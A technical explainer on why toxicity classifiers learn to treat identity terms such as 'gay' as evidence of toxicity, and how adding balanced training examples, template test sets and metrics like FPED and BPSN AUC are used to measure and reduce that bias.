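# Data supplementation and data augmentation for group-correlated labels in text classification, and their practical limits

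## How a classifier comes to treat a group's name as evidence

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as toxic and not toxic. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of texts that people have already labeled with the correct category. A label is group-correlated when the training texts that mention some demographic group carry it much more often than the rest do. A classifier that learns from such labels tends to count the mention of the group alone as evidence, so it may flag a comment as toxic because the writer mentions being gay.

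Two remedies change the training set without changing the program. Data supplementation means adding new labelled texts that mention the group until the texts mentioning it have the same mix of labels as the whole set. If too many of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, the additions will be mostly harmless comments containing "gay". Data augmentation, in the narrow sense used here, means adding copies of existing texts with the group changed and the label kept. Its usual form is gender swapping, where "he" becomes "she" and "actor" becomes "actress", so that sentences about women end up with the same mix of labels as sentences about men.

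### The Wikipedia comments

The standard example comes from Wikipedia's Talk Pages, where editors discuss (and fight over) articles. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier on 127,820 Talk Page comments and kept 31,866 more for testing. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, a toxic comment being a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make you leave a discussion". Overall, 9.6% of the comments are toxic. The share is higher, sometimes far higher, among comments that contain certain identity terms, meaning words or phrases that name a demographic group. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, give these counts:

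| Comments containing | Share toxic | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| any words (the whole collection) | 9.6% | 159,686 |
| "black" | 13.1% | 1,123 |
| "blind" | 14.8% | 257 |
| "Mexican" | 21.6% | 116 |
| "homosexual" | 34.4% | 202 |
| "gay" | 57.4% | 868 |

Only "gay" appears mostly in toxic texts. The toxic share of texts containing "blind" or "black" is not far above the average, and both words have many uses unrelated to people.

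Dixon and colleagues report the same imbalance by how often the term appears, with "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Multiplying 3% by the overall toxic share of 9.6% and dividing by 0.5% gives the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic, 57.6%, which matches the table up to rounding. Their list covers 51 identity terms, and some of them lack this link to toxicity. "Feminist" is as common in toxic comments as it is overall. "Bisexual" is rarer in toxic comments than overall, so it correlates with the non-toxic label, although at these frequencies that correlation rests on about one toxic comment.

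### Why training picks up the word

Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier to make its average error on the training set as small as possible. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes some of the simplest classifiers for Talk Page comments, which count words or short runs of characters and learn a weight for each. They minimise an error called cross-entropy. When each comment has a single correct label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to that label, so it is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one.

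Suppose a classifier has nothing to go on except whether a comment contains "gay". If it ignores the word and gives every comment the overall 9.6% chance of being toxic, its average penalty on the 868 comments is

0.574 × 2.34 + 0.426 × 0.10 ≈ 1.39,

where 2.34 is the penalty on a toxic comment and 0.10 the penalty on a harmless one. If it gives those comments a 57.4% chance instead, the average penalty falls to about 0.68. So training pushes the score up. In this stripped-down case the word alone multiplies the odds of "toxic" by nearly 13, and it would do so whatever the reason that word and label go together.

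A real classifier also has the rest of the comment as input, so it could in principle learn to rely on the insults. Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which can take neighbouring words into account. They attributed its failure to a shortage of counterexamples. With too little data, a model can reach a low training error without distinguishing insulting uses of "gay" from ordinary ones. The counts support this explanation. About 370 of the 868 comments are harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged all of them would lose less than a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy over the whole collection. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) says more generally that machine learning systems, left unconstrained, often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels".

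As a result, early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues call this false positive bias, where a false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw's technology rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic and "I am a man" as very low in toxicity. Jigsaw slides on the website of Data Council, a data conference, give scores from a naively trained model on a scale from 0 to 1. A notice that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

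How much harm this does depends on how the score is used. On a site that deletes everything above a cut-off, people who want to discuss gay life lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead use the score to decide which comments to review first, and publish each one after review, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which puts people who wrote about something else at a disadvantage. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish bias in the model from unfairness in a particular use of it.

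Let Y be the label and Z the group that a text mentions. The problem is that P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given the group, differs from P(Y), the probability of the label in general. Here P(toxic | gay) = 0.574 and P(toxic) = 0.096. Zhang and colleagues describe both supplementation and gender swapping as attempts to make the two probabilities equal in the training set. If they were equal, 9.6% of comments about gay people would be toxic, as in the rest of the collection, and the word "gay" on its own would not help predict the label.

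### Sampling, or the way people talk

There are two accounts of where the link comes from, and for the Wikipedia comments both seem to be partly right.

Wulczyn and colleagues drew a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia Talk Page comments for their training set, but only 0.9% were personal attacks, which left them short of examples to learn from. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. This raised the share of attacks in the combined set to 11.7%, thirteen times the rate in the random sample. Those labels recorded personal attacks, not toxicity, but 9.6% of the comments in the toxicity data were toxic, which suggests a similar mixture.

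In the toxicity data, "gay" occurs in about 3.2% of toxic comments and 0.26% of harmless ones. If those rates were the same at the original toxic share of 0.9%, about 10% of the comments containing "gay" would be toxic. This rough estimate assumes that the extra sampling changed the number of toxic comments but not their content, which can't be quite right, since people blocked for personal attacks may well have favourite insults. On this estimate, "gay" was already linked to toxicity before the extra sampling, which turned it from a word found mostly in harmless comments into one found mostly in toxic ones.

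Ten percent is still about eleven times 0.9%, and explaining the remaining gap requires the other explanation, that people use the names of some groups as insults more often than the names of others. A person familiar with Jigsaw gave Fortune this explanation, adding that comments containing such phrases were very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language too. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Jigsaw's models, gives the extreme example of a dataset in which every comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack. A model trained on that data would probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

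Borkan and colleagues list labellers' biases as a possible source of the link between a group's name and a label, along with sampling and the make-up of the online population. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge each comment, and the workers' agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With agreement at that level, some workers may have reacted to a group's name rather than to the comment.

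*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls the two kinds of cause statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, including skewed sampling and faulty labelling. Societal bias is what remains when the data are representative and accurate but record an objectionable state of affairs.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that methods for making algorithms fair rest on assumptions about how the recorded data relate to the quality the decision is meant to be based on, a relationship nobody can observe directly. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record is close to the truth, so a difference between groups in the record is a real difference. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the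 quality that matters, so any difference in the record comes from the recording. Which assumption someone accepts affects whether they should want to remove the link between a group's name and a label.

If sampling or labelling produced the link between a group's name and the toxic label, removing it corrects a mistake. The link will be weaker in live comments than in the training data, so the classifier should do better if it relies on it less. If the link is real, the name carries some information about live comments too, and ignoring it may slightly reduce average accuracy. The argument for removal then has to be about who bears the errors. Someone who writes "I am a gay man" should not have the comment removed because strangers use the word as an insult. That argument looks strong for toxicity, since whatever makes a comment toxic is in the text, where a better classifier could find it.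 Zhang and colleagues in effect treat a real link as a sampling problem too, by modelling social prejudice as a skewed selection from an ideal world in which group and label are unrelated.

Hate speech is a harder case because it is usually defined as attacking people for belonging to a protected group. A text that mentions no group is therefore unlikely to qualify, so the mention of a group is legitimate evidence. Here one would want to even out only the difference between one group and another.

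### Groups in the text and groups behind it

This section concerns the groups a text mentions, not the groups its author belongs to. A text may mention a group its author belongs to, as in "I am a gay man", but a parent writing about a gay son also uses the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues chose to work with content partly because information about authors is often unavailable.

The difference between bias against a group's name and bias against the way its members write is clearest with dialect. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service Jigsaw has run since 2017, disproportionately flags African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no identity term, so balancing the labels on comments that contain "black" would leave it unchanged.

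### Where these classifiers run in 2026

Perspective was originally used to moderate comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also ran it over the text they had collected for training and dropped whatever it flagged. Researchers then used it to grade the finished models' output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a classifier that over-flags identity terms does damage at both steps, because the filter removes harmless writing by and about minorities, and grading with the same tool cannot reveal the loss.

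Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI in general is more capable. Some users have moved to general-purpose language models, a switch that people were recommending to one another on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software. Others can use OpenAI's moderation service or guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which check text against a written policy.

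It is less clear whether these replacements still have false positive bias. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran general models and guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items. Two of the general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless self-disclosure much like the 2017 examples. But Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its mistake on that sentence may have little to do with the group.

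A cleaner test holds the sentence fixed and changes only the group. Wang and Song did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), using 421 sentence templates, seven groups and four current language models. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had at first seemed to over-flag harmless statements about Black people, flagging 10.4% of them against 3.6% or less for other groups. But 8 of its 13 errors were on slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which the test set includes only for some groups. On matched sentences the excess shrank to 3.6 points, and the lower end of its margin of error was just above zero.

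Two of the models still made the opposite error, missing hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and did not flag it, but flagged the same sentence about trans people.

The sentences in this test are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese developers. The models also worked from written instructions, so the user had no labelled comments of their own to rebalance. Anyone who trains a classifier on labelled comments still has the original problem. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Its documentation includes a warning about bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

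## Checking the training data and the classifier for the link

A link between group and label can appear in both the labelled training comments and the trained classifier's scores. Counting the labels for each group in the comments comes first because it takes little work and shows which groups the later tests have to cover.

### Counting labels by term and by length

An analyst lists identity terms, counts the training texts that contain each one, and compares the share of those texts that carry each label with the share in the whole set. These shares are uncertain when few texts contain the term. For example, 21.6% of the 116 Wikipedia comments containing "Mexican" are toxic, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 29%.

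The next step is to repeat the count within bands of text length, because a term can look harmless overall and still be a strong signal of toxicity in short texts. Toxic comments tend to be shorter than others, and Dixon and colleagues found that their classifier was sensitive to length. Suppose 100 short comments containing a term are 50% toxic and 900 long ones are 5% toxic. Together they are 9.5% toxic, almost exactly the Wikipedia average. But if only 20% of all short comments are toxic, a classifier can still learn to associate the term with toxicity in short comments.

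A word list misses groups that people describe without naming. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers read 450,000 comments from online forums and mark which groups each comment referred to, so that "same-sex marriage" counted as a mention of gay people. In the full collection of 1.8 million comments, 8.0% are toxic. The share is 28.4% for comments that mention gay people, but it is also above the overall rate for comments that mention heterosexual people (22.8%), men (15.0%) and women (13.7%). "Male" is therefore associated with toxicity relative to all comments, but barely so relative to "female". Both comparisons are worth recording because they call for different repairs.

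Marking groups by hand is slow, so one shortcut is to mark only a sample. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, uses Bernstein bounds to study what conclusions such a sample can support. These bounds limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

### Why the ordinary test set hides the bias

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out texts from the same collection as the training set, so the test texts have the same skew. Because most Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic, a classifier that flags all of them is right more often than not, and relying on the word improves its test score. Such comments are also too rare for errors on them to change the overall score much.

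AUC, the usual summary of performance, is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the ordinary test set, the original classifier of Dixon and colleagues had an AUC of 0.960 and the version they retrained on supplemented data had 0.959, so this test alone gave no reason to prefer the retrained version, which was less biased. On sentences written to test for bias, the original had 0.952 and the retrained version had 0.960.

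### Template test sets

A template test set removes the skew by putting every identity term in the same phrases. Someone writes toxic and non-toxic phrases with a gap in them, then fills the gap with each term in turn. Dixon and colleagues used phrases such as the harmless "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all ___". With 50 terms they produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. In such a set the term gives no information about the label, so P(Y | Z) = P(Y). If the classifier makes more mistakes on one term than on another, the rest of the sentence can't be the reason.

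Not every public test set has this property. HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers. By the counts in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), 77% of its cases about Muslims are hateful, against 73% for women and 68% for gay people. All 292 cases with no target group are non-hateful, so the mention of any group is a clue to the label. Wang and Song took their 421 matched templates from HateCheck, and these restore the balance between groups, with 77% of the cases hateful for each group.

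They then measured each group's excess error. For each template, take 1 if the classifier got the group's version wrong and 0 if it got it right, subtract the average for the other six groups on the same template, and average the result over all templates. A template that a model misses for women and catches for everyone else adds 1 to the women's total and subtracts one sixth from each of the others. (A related measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, tracks how far the score moves when only the group's name changes.)

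### Comparing error rates across terms

Dixon and colleagues summarised the errors on their template set in two numbers. Most classifiers return a score, so the user first has to choose a cut-off above which a text counts as toxic. Dixon and colleagues chose the one at which the two kinds of error were equally frequent on the ordinary test set. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts that it misses. With FPRₜ and FNRₜ for the rates on sentences containing the term t, the equality differences are

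FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

If two terms have false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and appear in the same number of sentences, the overall rate is 0.20, and FPED = |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.20.

FPED adds up the gaps for all the terms, so it grows with the number of terms and can't be compared between lists of different lengths. Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for their original classifier, but the maximum for a single classifier with 50 terms is 50, because no gap can exceed 1. They trained each version ten times, and the figure appears to be the total over the ten runs. Zhang and colleagues give it as 7.413, an average gap of about 15 percentage points per term.

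The absolute values also hide whether a term's error rate is above or below average, so finding out which groups face which error requires the separate rates for each term. On a larger set of forum comments, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing "gay" more often than average, and missed toxic sentences containing "straight" more often than average.

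Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that neither number measures accuracy. A classifier that calls every text toxic has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0, both overall and for every term, so its FPED and FNED are both 0, the best possible value. Its AUC is 0.5, because it gives every text the same score. A real classifier's errors can also become more even while it gets worse at the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector of sexist tweets on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) from which other researchers had removed gender associations, FPED fell from 0.147 to 0.049. But the AUC on the templates also fell, from 0.673 to 0.624, which means the classifier was worse at telling sexist sentences from harmless ones. Equality differences therefore need to be reported together with AUC.

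### Measures that need no cut-off

FPED and FNED describe a classifier at one cut-off and can change a great deal at another. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, but computing it separately for each group can miss the bias. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example in which a classifier scores all comments containing "short" too high, whether toxic or harmless. It still ranks the toxic comments in that group above the harmless ones, so the group's AUC is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The bias appears only when the same cut-off is applied to comments from different groups.

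Borkan and colleagues therefore compute three AUCs for each group, treating all texts that do not mention the group as the background:

| Measure | Harmless texts from | Toxic texts from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group | the background | false positives for the group |
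| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group | false negatives for the group |

On the template set, the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier had an excellent subgroup AUC (0.98) and BNSP AUC (1.0) for "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. This means the classifier was more likely than not to score a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic sentence that didn't contain the word. For "gay", the BPSN AUC was 0.57.

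Smaller shifts leave all three AUCs near 1, because the harmless sentences score higher than before but still below the toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap to detect these shifts. It compares harmless texts about the group with harmless texts about others, and does the same for toxic texts. The gap is 0 when neither side tends to score higher and 0.5 when texts about the group always score higher. For "black" the BPSN AUC was 0.99, but the gap among harmless sentences was 0.26, so a harmless sentence containing "black" outscored a harmless sentence without it about 76% of the time. Such a gap matters mostly where moderators sort comments by score.

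Dixon and colleagues introduced pinned AUC, an earlier attempt at the same problem. It is the AUC of a mixture of two equally large samples, one of texts about a single group and one of all texts. In the invented example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two terms, so it identifies the right group. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same researchers, warns that the measure can obscure bias unless the evaluator carefully controls the share of each label in the test data.

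The reason is that pinned AUC averages over four kinds of pair, since the harmless text and the toxic text can each come from the group or the background. The weight of each kind depends on how many toxic and harmless texts the group has. For example, the first Perspective classifier has values of 0.98, 0.57 and 1.0 for "gay". If we assume 1.0 for pairs within the background and half the texts on each side are toxic, all four kinds count equally and pinned AUC is about 0.89. Deleting half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" lowers the weight on the 0.57 from 25% to 17% and raises pinned AUC to 0.92, although the classifier is unchanged. This flaw does little harm on a template set, where every term has the same label shares, but in real comments the shares differ greatly from group to group. Borkan and colleagues avoid the problem by never mixing two groups on the same side of a comparison.

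### When three definitions of fairness agree

There is a further reason to test on data in which group and label are independent. Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a flag. Researchers commonly use three definitions of a fair classifier:

- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ | Y, Z) = P(Ŷ | Y). The error rates are the same for every group.
- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ | Z) = P(Ŷ). The classifier flags the same share of texts about every group.
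- Predictive parity: P(Y | Ŷ = 1, Z) = P(Y | Ŷ = 1). A flag is correct equally often for every group.

In general these conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that if P(Y | Z) = P(Y) in the test data, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies the other two. For statistical parity, split the flags by true label:

P(Ŷ | Z) = Σᵧ P(Ŷ | Y = y, Z) P(Y = y | Z)

Equalized odds removes Z from the first factor and independence removes it from the second. What remains is P(Ŷ). For predictive parity, Bayes' rule gives

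P(Y | Ŷ = 1, Z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, Z) P(Y | Z) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)

and Z drops out of all three terms, out of the last one by the result just proved.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones in every group. On a template set where half the sentences for each term are toxic, it flags 50% of the sentences for every term, and 90% of its flags are correct. With the same error rates on the Wikipedia comments, it would flag 56% of comments containing "gay" and 18% of comments overall. Its flags would be correct 92% of the time for "gay" and 49% overall. Equalized odds still holds, but the other two definitions fail.

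So on a balanced test set it is enough to compare error rates. Comparing only how often the classifier flags each group can miss differences in accuracy. If half the texts about each of two groups are toxic, a classifier that makes no errors on one group and mislabels 20% of both the toxic and the non-toxic texts about the other still flags half the texts about each. The theorem does not apply to live comments, where the label shares differ again and someone has to decide which definition matters.

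### Whether template results hold for real comments

Template sentences are short and blunt. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, trained on forum comments, had an AUC of 0.993 on the templates but only 0.928 on real comments. Sentences such as "I hate all ___" do not test whether a classifier recognises insinuation or sarcasm about a group, and a template set covers only the terms its author listed. Bias can also be associated with topics, which a list of identity terms would not reveal. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that the false positives of language models used as moderators were most strongly associated with political themes.

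Measured bias also depends on the exact wording of the templates. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded five of Jigsaw's templates in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for instance by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". On a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments, the rewording lowered FPED from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised FNED from 1.22 to 2.77. That 25% fall in FPED is close to the 29% fall that Dixon and colleagues achieved by supplementing their data. Comparing two classifiers on identical sentences is still fair, but an FPED value means little without its templates. The value may also depend mostly on one template, since a single template supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences that Seshadri and colleagues used.

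Developers could also tune a model to a published test, and the model would then look unbiased only in the original wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this by rewording a test that asks models to rate places on qualities such as the residents' intelligence. It compared the two wordings on two closed models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, and neither was less biased under the original wording.

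Borkan and colleagues made the most direct comparison with real text. They ran two versions of Perspective's classifier, from before and after Jigsaw supplemented its training data, on templates and on human-labelled real comments. The real comments showed more bias, but the worst-affected groups were largely the same. The templates were a poorer guide to how much the added data had helped. On the templates, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was clear among those shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples, but much smaller across comments of all lengths.

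A recent and much larger test is more favourable to artificial sentences. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to write about 1,000 varied sentences per task, put different names into them, and measured how far each name shifted a model's judgement. It did the same with sentences from four real datasets, including news text and tweets. The shifts in artificial and real sentences had correlations between 0.74 and 0.98, which is good evidence that varied artificial sentences can rank names correctly. But the names belonged to politicians, parties, companies and news sources, not demographic groups. And because names were swapped into the real sentences too, the result concerns wording and does not cover the ways people actually talk about one group and not another.

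There is no substitute for a labelled sample of the texts the classifier will see. *HateDay* (2024) is one example, with 240,000 annotated tweets drawn at random from a single day on Twitter, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. But hate speech is rare, so even a large random sample may contain few examples. If 0.9% of tweets were hateful, matching the rate of personal attacks in the random sample of Wikipedia comments, 20,000 tweets would contain about 180 hateful ones across all the groups. A sample of that size can reveal false positives for groups people mention often, but it has too few hateful tweets about smaller groups to show reliably how often the classifier misses them.

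### What to record before changing any data

Whoever plans to add or alter training texts needs a baseline to judge the result against. At a minimum it should contain:

- for each identity term and length band, the number of training texts and the share with each label
- the AUC on the ordinary test set
- the AUC, FPED and FNED on a template set with several wordings of each phrase, along with the cut-off and the two error rates for each term
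- the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for each group on a labelled sample of real texts, with the number of toxic and harmless texts behind each value

All the classifier's figures should come from several training runs, because training on the same data gives a slightly different classifier each time. Dixon and colleagues also trained a control version with 4,620 extra texts chosen at random rather than for balance. Its FPED was 7.8 per run, compared with 7.4 for the original, so a difference of 0.4 on that test is not evidence that balancing the data had an effect.

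## Working out how many examples to add

The counts for a term determine how many texts to add. Suppose n training texts contain the term, a share r of them is toxic, and the toxic share of the whole set is p. Adding m harmless texts with the term leaves the number of toxic ones at rn and raises the total to n + m. The new share should equal p:

rn / (n + m) = p, so m = n(r/p − 1)

For "gay", n = 868, r = 0.574 and p = 0.096, which gives

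m = 868 × (0.574/0.096 − 1) ≈ 4,320

That is five times the number of comments containing "gay" that the collection had to begin with. The same calculation for the other terms counted by Zhang and colleagues gives much smaller numbers:

| Term | Comments | Share toxic | Harmless texts to add | Additions per existing comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 868 | 57.4% | 4,320 | 5.0 |
| "homosexual" | 202 | 34.4% | 520 | 2.6 |
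| "black" | 1,123 | 13.1% | 410 | 0.4 |
| "Mexican" | 116 | 21.6% | 145 | 1.3 |
| "blind" | 257 | 14.8% | 140 | 0.5 |

Deleting toxic comments would reach the same share with far fewer changes, about 460 deletions for "gay". But only 498 toxic comments contain the word, so this would remove nearly every example of its use in abuse.

Three details affect the result. The first is which comments to count. The figures above cover training and test comments together, but only 80% of those are for training. If "gay" is equally common in both sets, the training set alone needs about 3,460 additions.

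The additions also lower p, because they are all harmless. The exact solution uses the toxic share among comments *without* the term, which is 9.34% for "gay", and gives about 4,470 examples. The 3% difference hardly matters for one term but can add up over many.

Sampling error matters more. The true toxic share for "Mexican" could plausibly be between 14% and 29%, so the right number of additions could be between about 50 and 230.

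### Matching the lengths

Dixon and colleagues did not apply the formula to each term as a whole. They divided the comments into length buckets and brought the term's toxic share in each bucket into line with the rest of the data. An invented term shows what can go wrong otherwise. It occurs in 600 short comments, 70% of them toxic, and in 400 long ones, 30% of them toxic. Ignoring length, the formula asks for 4,625 harmless texts. Suppose they all turn out to be long:

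| Toxic share | Short comments | Long comments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments in the collection | 16% | 6% | 9.6% |
| Comments with the term, at the start | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| After adding 4,625 long texts | 70% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| After adding 2,025 short and 1,600 long texts | 16% | 6% | 11.7% |

The third row has the intended overall share, but a classifier can still learn to associate the term with toxicity in short comments and with harmlessness in long ones. The second association is a new bias. The additions would also do little for short sentences such as "I am a gay man", which prompted them.

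Matching by length removes both patterns and, in this example, needs 1,000 fewer additions. The overall toxic share ends up at 11.7% rather than 9.6%, which is correct because comments with this term are shorter than average and short comments are more often toxic.

Dixon and colleagues write that they found balancing by length especially important, but they did not report results without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Length buckets also divide counts that are already small. A rare term may have only a handful of comments in each bucket, so a few wide buckets are safer than many narrow ones.

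### What 4,620 added texts changed

Dixon and colleagues compared their original classifier with one trained on 4,620 extra harmless texts, which they chose to fill the shortfall for the terms with the most unbalanced labels. The control version added the same number of texts, chosen at random from the same source. These were about as long as the balancing texts, according to *Unintended Bias Analysis*, Conversation AI's code and documentation for the experiment.

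The table gives FPED and FNED per training run, which is a tenth of the totals in the original paper.

| | Original | Random additions | Balancing additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary test set | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED | 7.41 | 7.77 | 5.29 |
| FNED | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.07 |

The control, which added random texts, makes this experiment convincing. Both sets of additions enlarged the training data by 3.6%, lowered its toxic share from 9.6% to about 9.3%, and brought in the same kind of text. Only the balancing texts reduced the bias, so they worked because they contained the right terms. The control did slightly worse than the original on every measure in the table.

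FPED fell by 29%, so about 70% of the gap in false positives remained. Across the 50 terms, the average distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 15 percentage points to 11. The remaining gap may be partly due to FPED covering every term, while the added examples covered only the worst ones.

Perspective's own classifier has the same limit. Borkan and colleagues found that it did not improve between the first and sixth versions for groups, such as black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless texts.

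A second test went much better. Zhang and colleagues supplemented the 1.8 million forum comments with 15,249 labelled comments from the Wikipedia collection, and FPED on the templates fell 94%, from 3.088 to 0.180. The network, the data and the source of the additions all differed from the first test, so the better result can't be attributed to any one of them.

One likely contributor is that the errors were concentrated on a few terms, which is the kind of problem targeted additions can fix. The original forum classifier wrongly flagged only 3.5% of harmless template sentences. For FPED to reach 3.088 at that overall rate, nearly all the false positives must have fallen on at most about five of the 50 terms.

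### Why false negatives hardly move

In the forum test, FNED fell only from 3.317 to 3.111, which was not statistically significant. In the Wikipedia test, it fell by 16%. Dixon and colleagues expected a weak effect because they had added only harmless texts. Such texts show the classifier that people mention gay life without insulting anyone, but they contain no new abuse, so they can't help it recognise attacks it misses. For a term like "straight", where the forum classifier tended to miss toxic sentences, more harmless examples would lower scores that were already too low.

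Even when FNED falls, the classifier may miss more abuse of gay people. A classifier that treats "gay" as evidence of toxicity misses few toxic sentences containing the word, so its false negative rate for "gay" is below average. Adding examples that weaken this association raises that rate towards the average, which lowers FNED.

Something similar happened to Perspective. *FATES Bias Analysis*, the Jigsaw notebook behind the comparison by Borkan and colleagues, gives the figures for real comments shorter than 100 characters. A low BPSN AUC means false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means missed toxic comments.

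| Group mentioned | Short comments | BPSN AUC, version 1 → 6 | BNSP AUC, version 1 → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay or lesbian | 743 | 0.575 → 0.824 | 0.981 → 0.927 |
| transgender | 183 | 0.823 → 0.890 | 0.925 → 0.896 |
| Muslim | 1,624 | 0.813 → 0.883 | 0.941 → 0.929 |
| black (no additions) | 1,054 | 0.786 → 0.755 | 0.945 → 0.969 |
| Asian (no additions) | 437 | 0.919 → 0.902 | 0.918 → 0.933 |

The first three groups improved on false positives and got worse on false negatives, while the two groups without additions did the reverse. We would expect this if much of the change came from moving all of a group's scores up or down together. Toxic comments about gay people outscored other toxic comments 61% of the time in version 1 and 42% of the time in version 6. Scores for harmless comments about gay people came down too, but these comments still outscored other harmless comments 80% of the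 time.

There was some real learning as well. Within the comments about gay people, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.768, so the classifier had become better at telling the toxic ones from the rest. (The two versions may also differ in ways unrelated to the added texts.)

Where a term appears too *rarely* in toxic texts, the remedy is to add toxic ones. The number needed is

k = n(p − r) / (1 − p)

For "bisexual" in the Wikipedia comments, this comes to about three. A classifier will not learn much about abuse of bisexual people from three comments, even if the label share is correct. It makes more sense to add toxic and harmless texts together. At a toxic share of 9.6%, each added toxic text needs 9.4 harmless ones to maintain that share.

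### Adding toxic examples in bulk

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, tried a more drastic rebalancing on the forum comments. They counted a comment as mentioning an identity if at least one labeller thought it did. By that broad definition, 14.9% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 6.8% of the others. Closing that gap in the 405,130 comments with identity labels would take about 270,000 additional texts, if all of them were harmless.

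They instead sorted the comments into four categories, toxic and harmless, with and without an identity. They then sampled 50,000 for each, repeating or dropping comments as necessary and adding machine-made paraphrases of template sentences. This made label and identity independent, but it also raised the toxic share of the training data from about 8% to 50%. For their best classifier, a small neural network working from word frequencies, the results on the original test set were:

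| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| False positive rate, identity mentioned | 3% | 11% |
| False positive rate, no identity mentioned | 1% | 6% |

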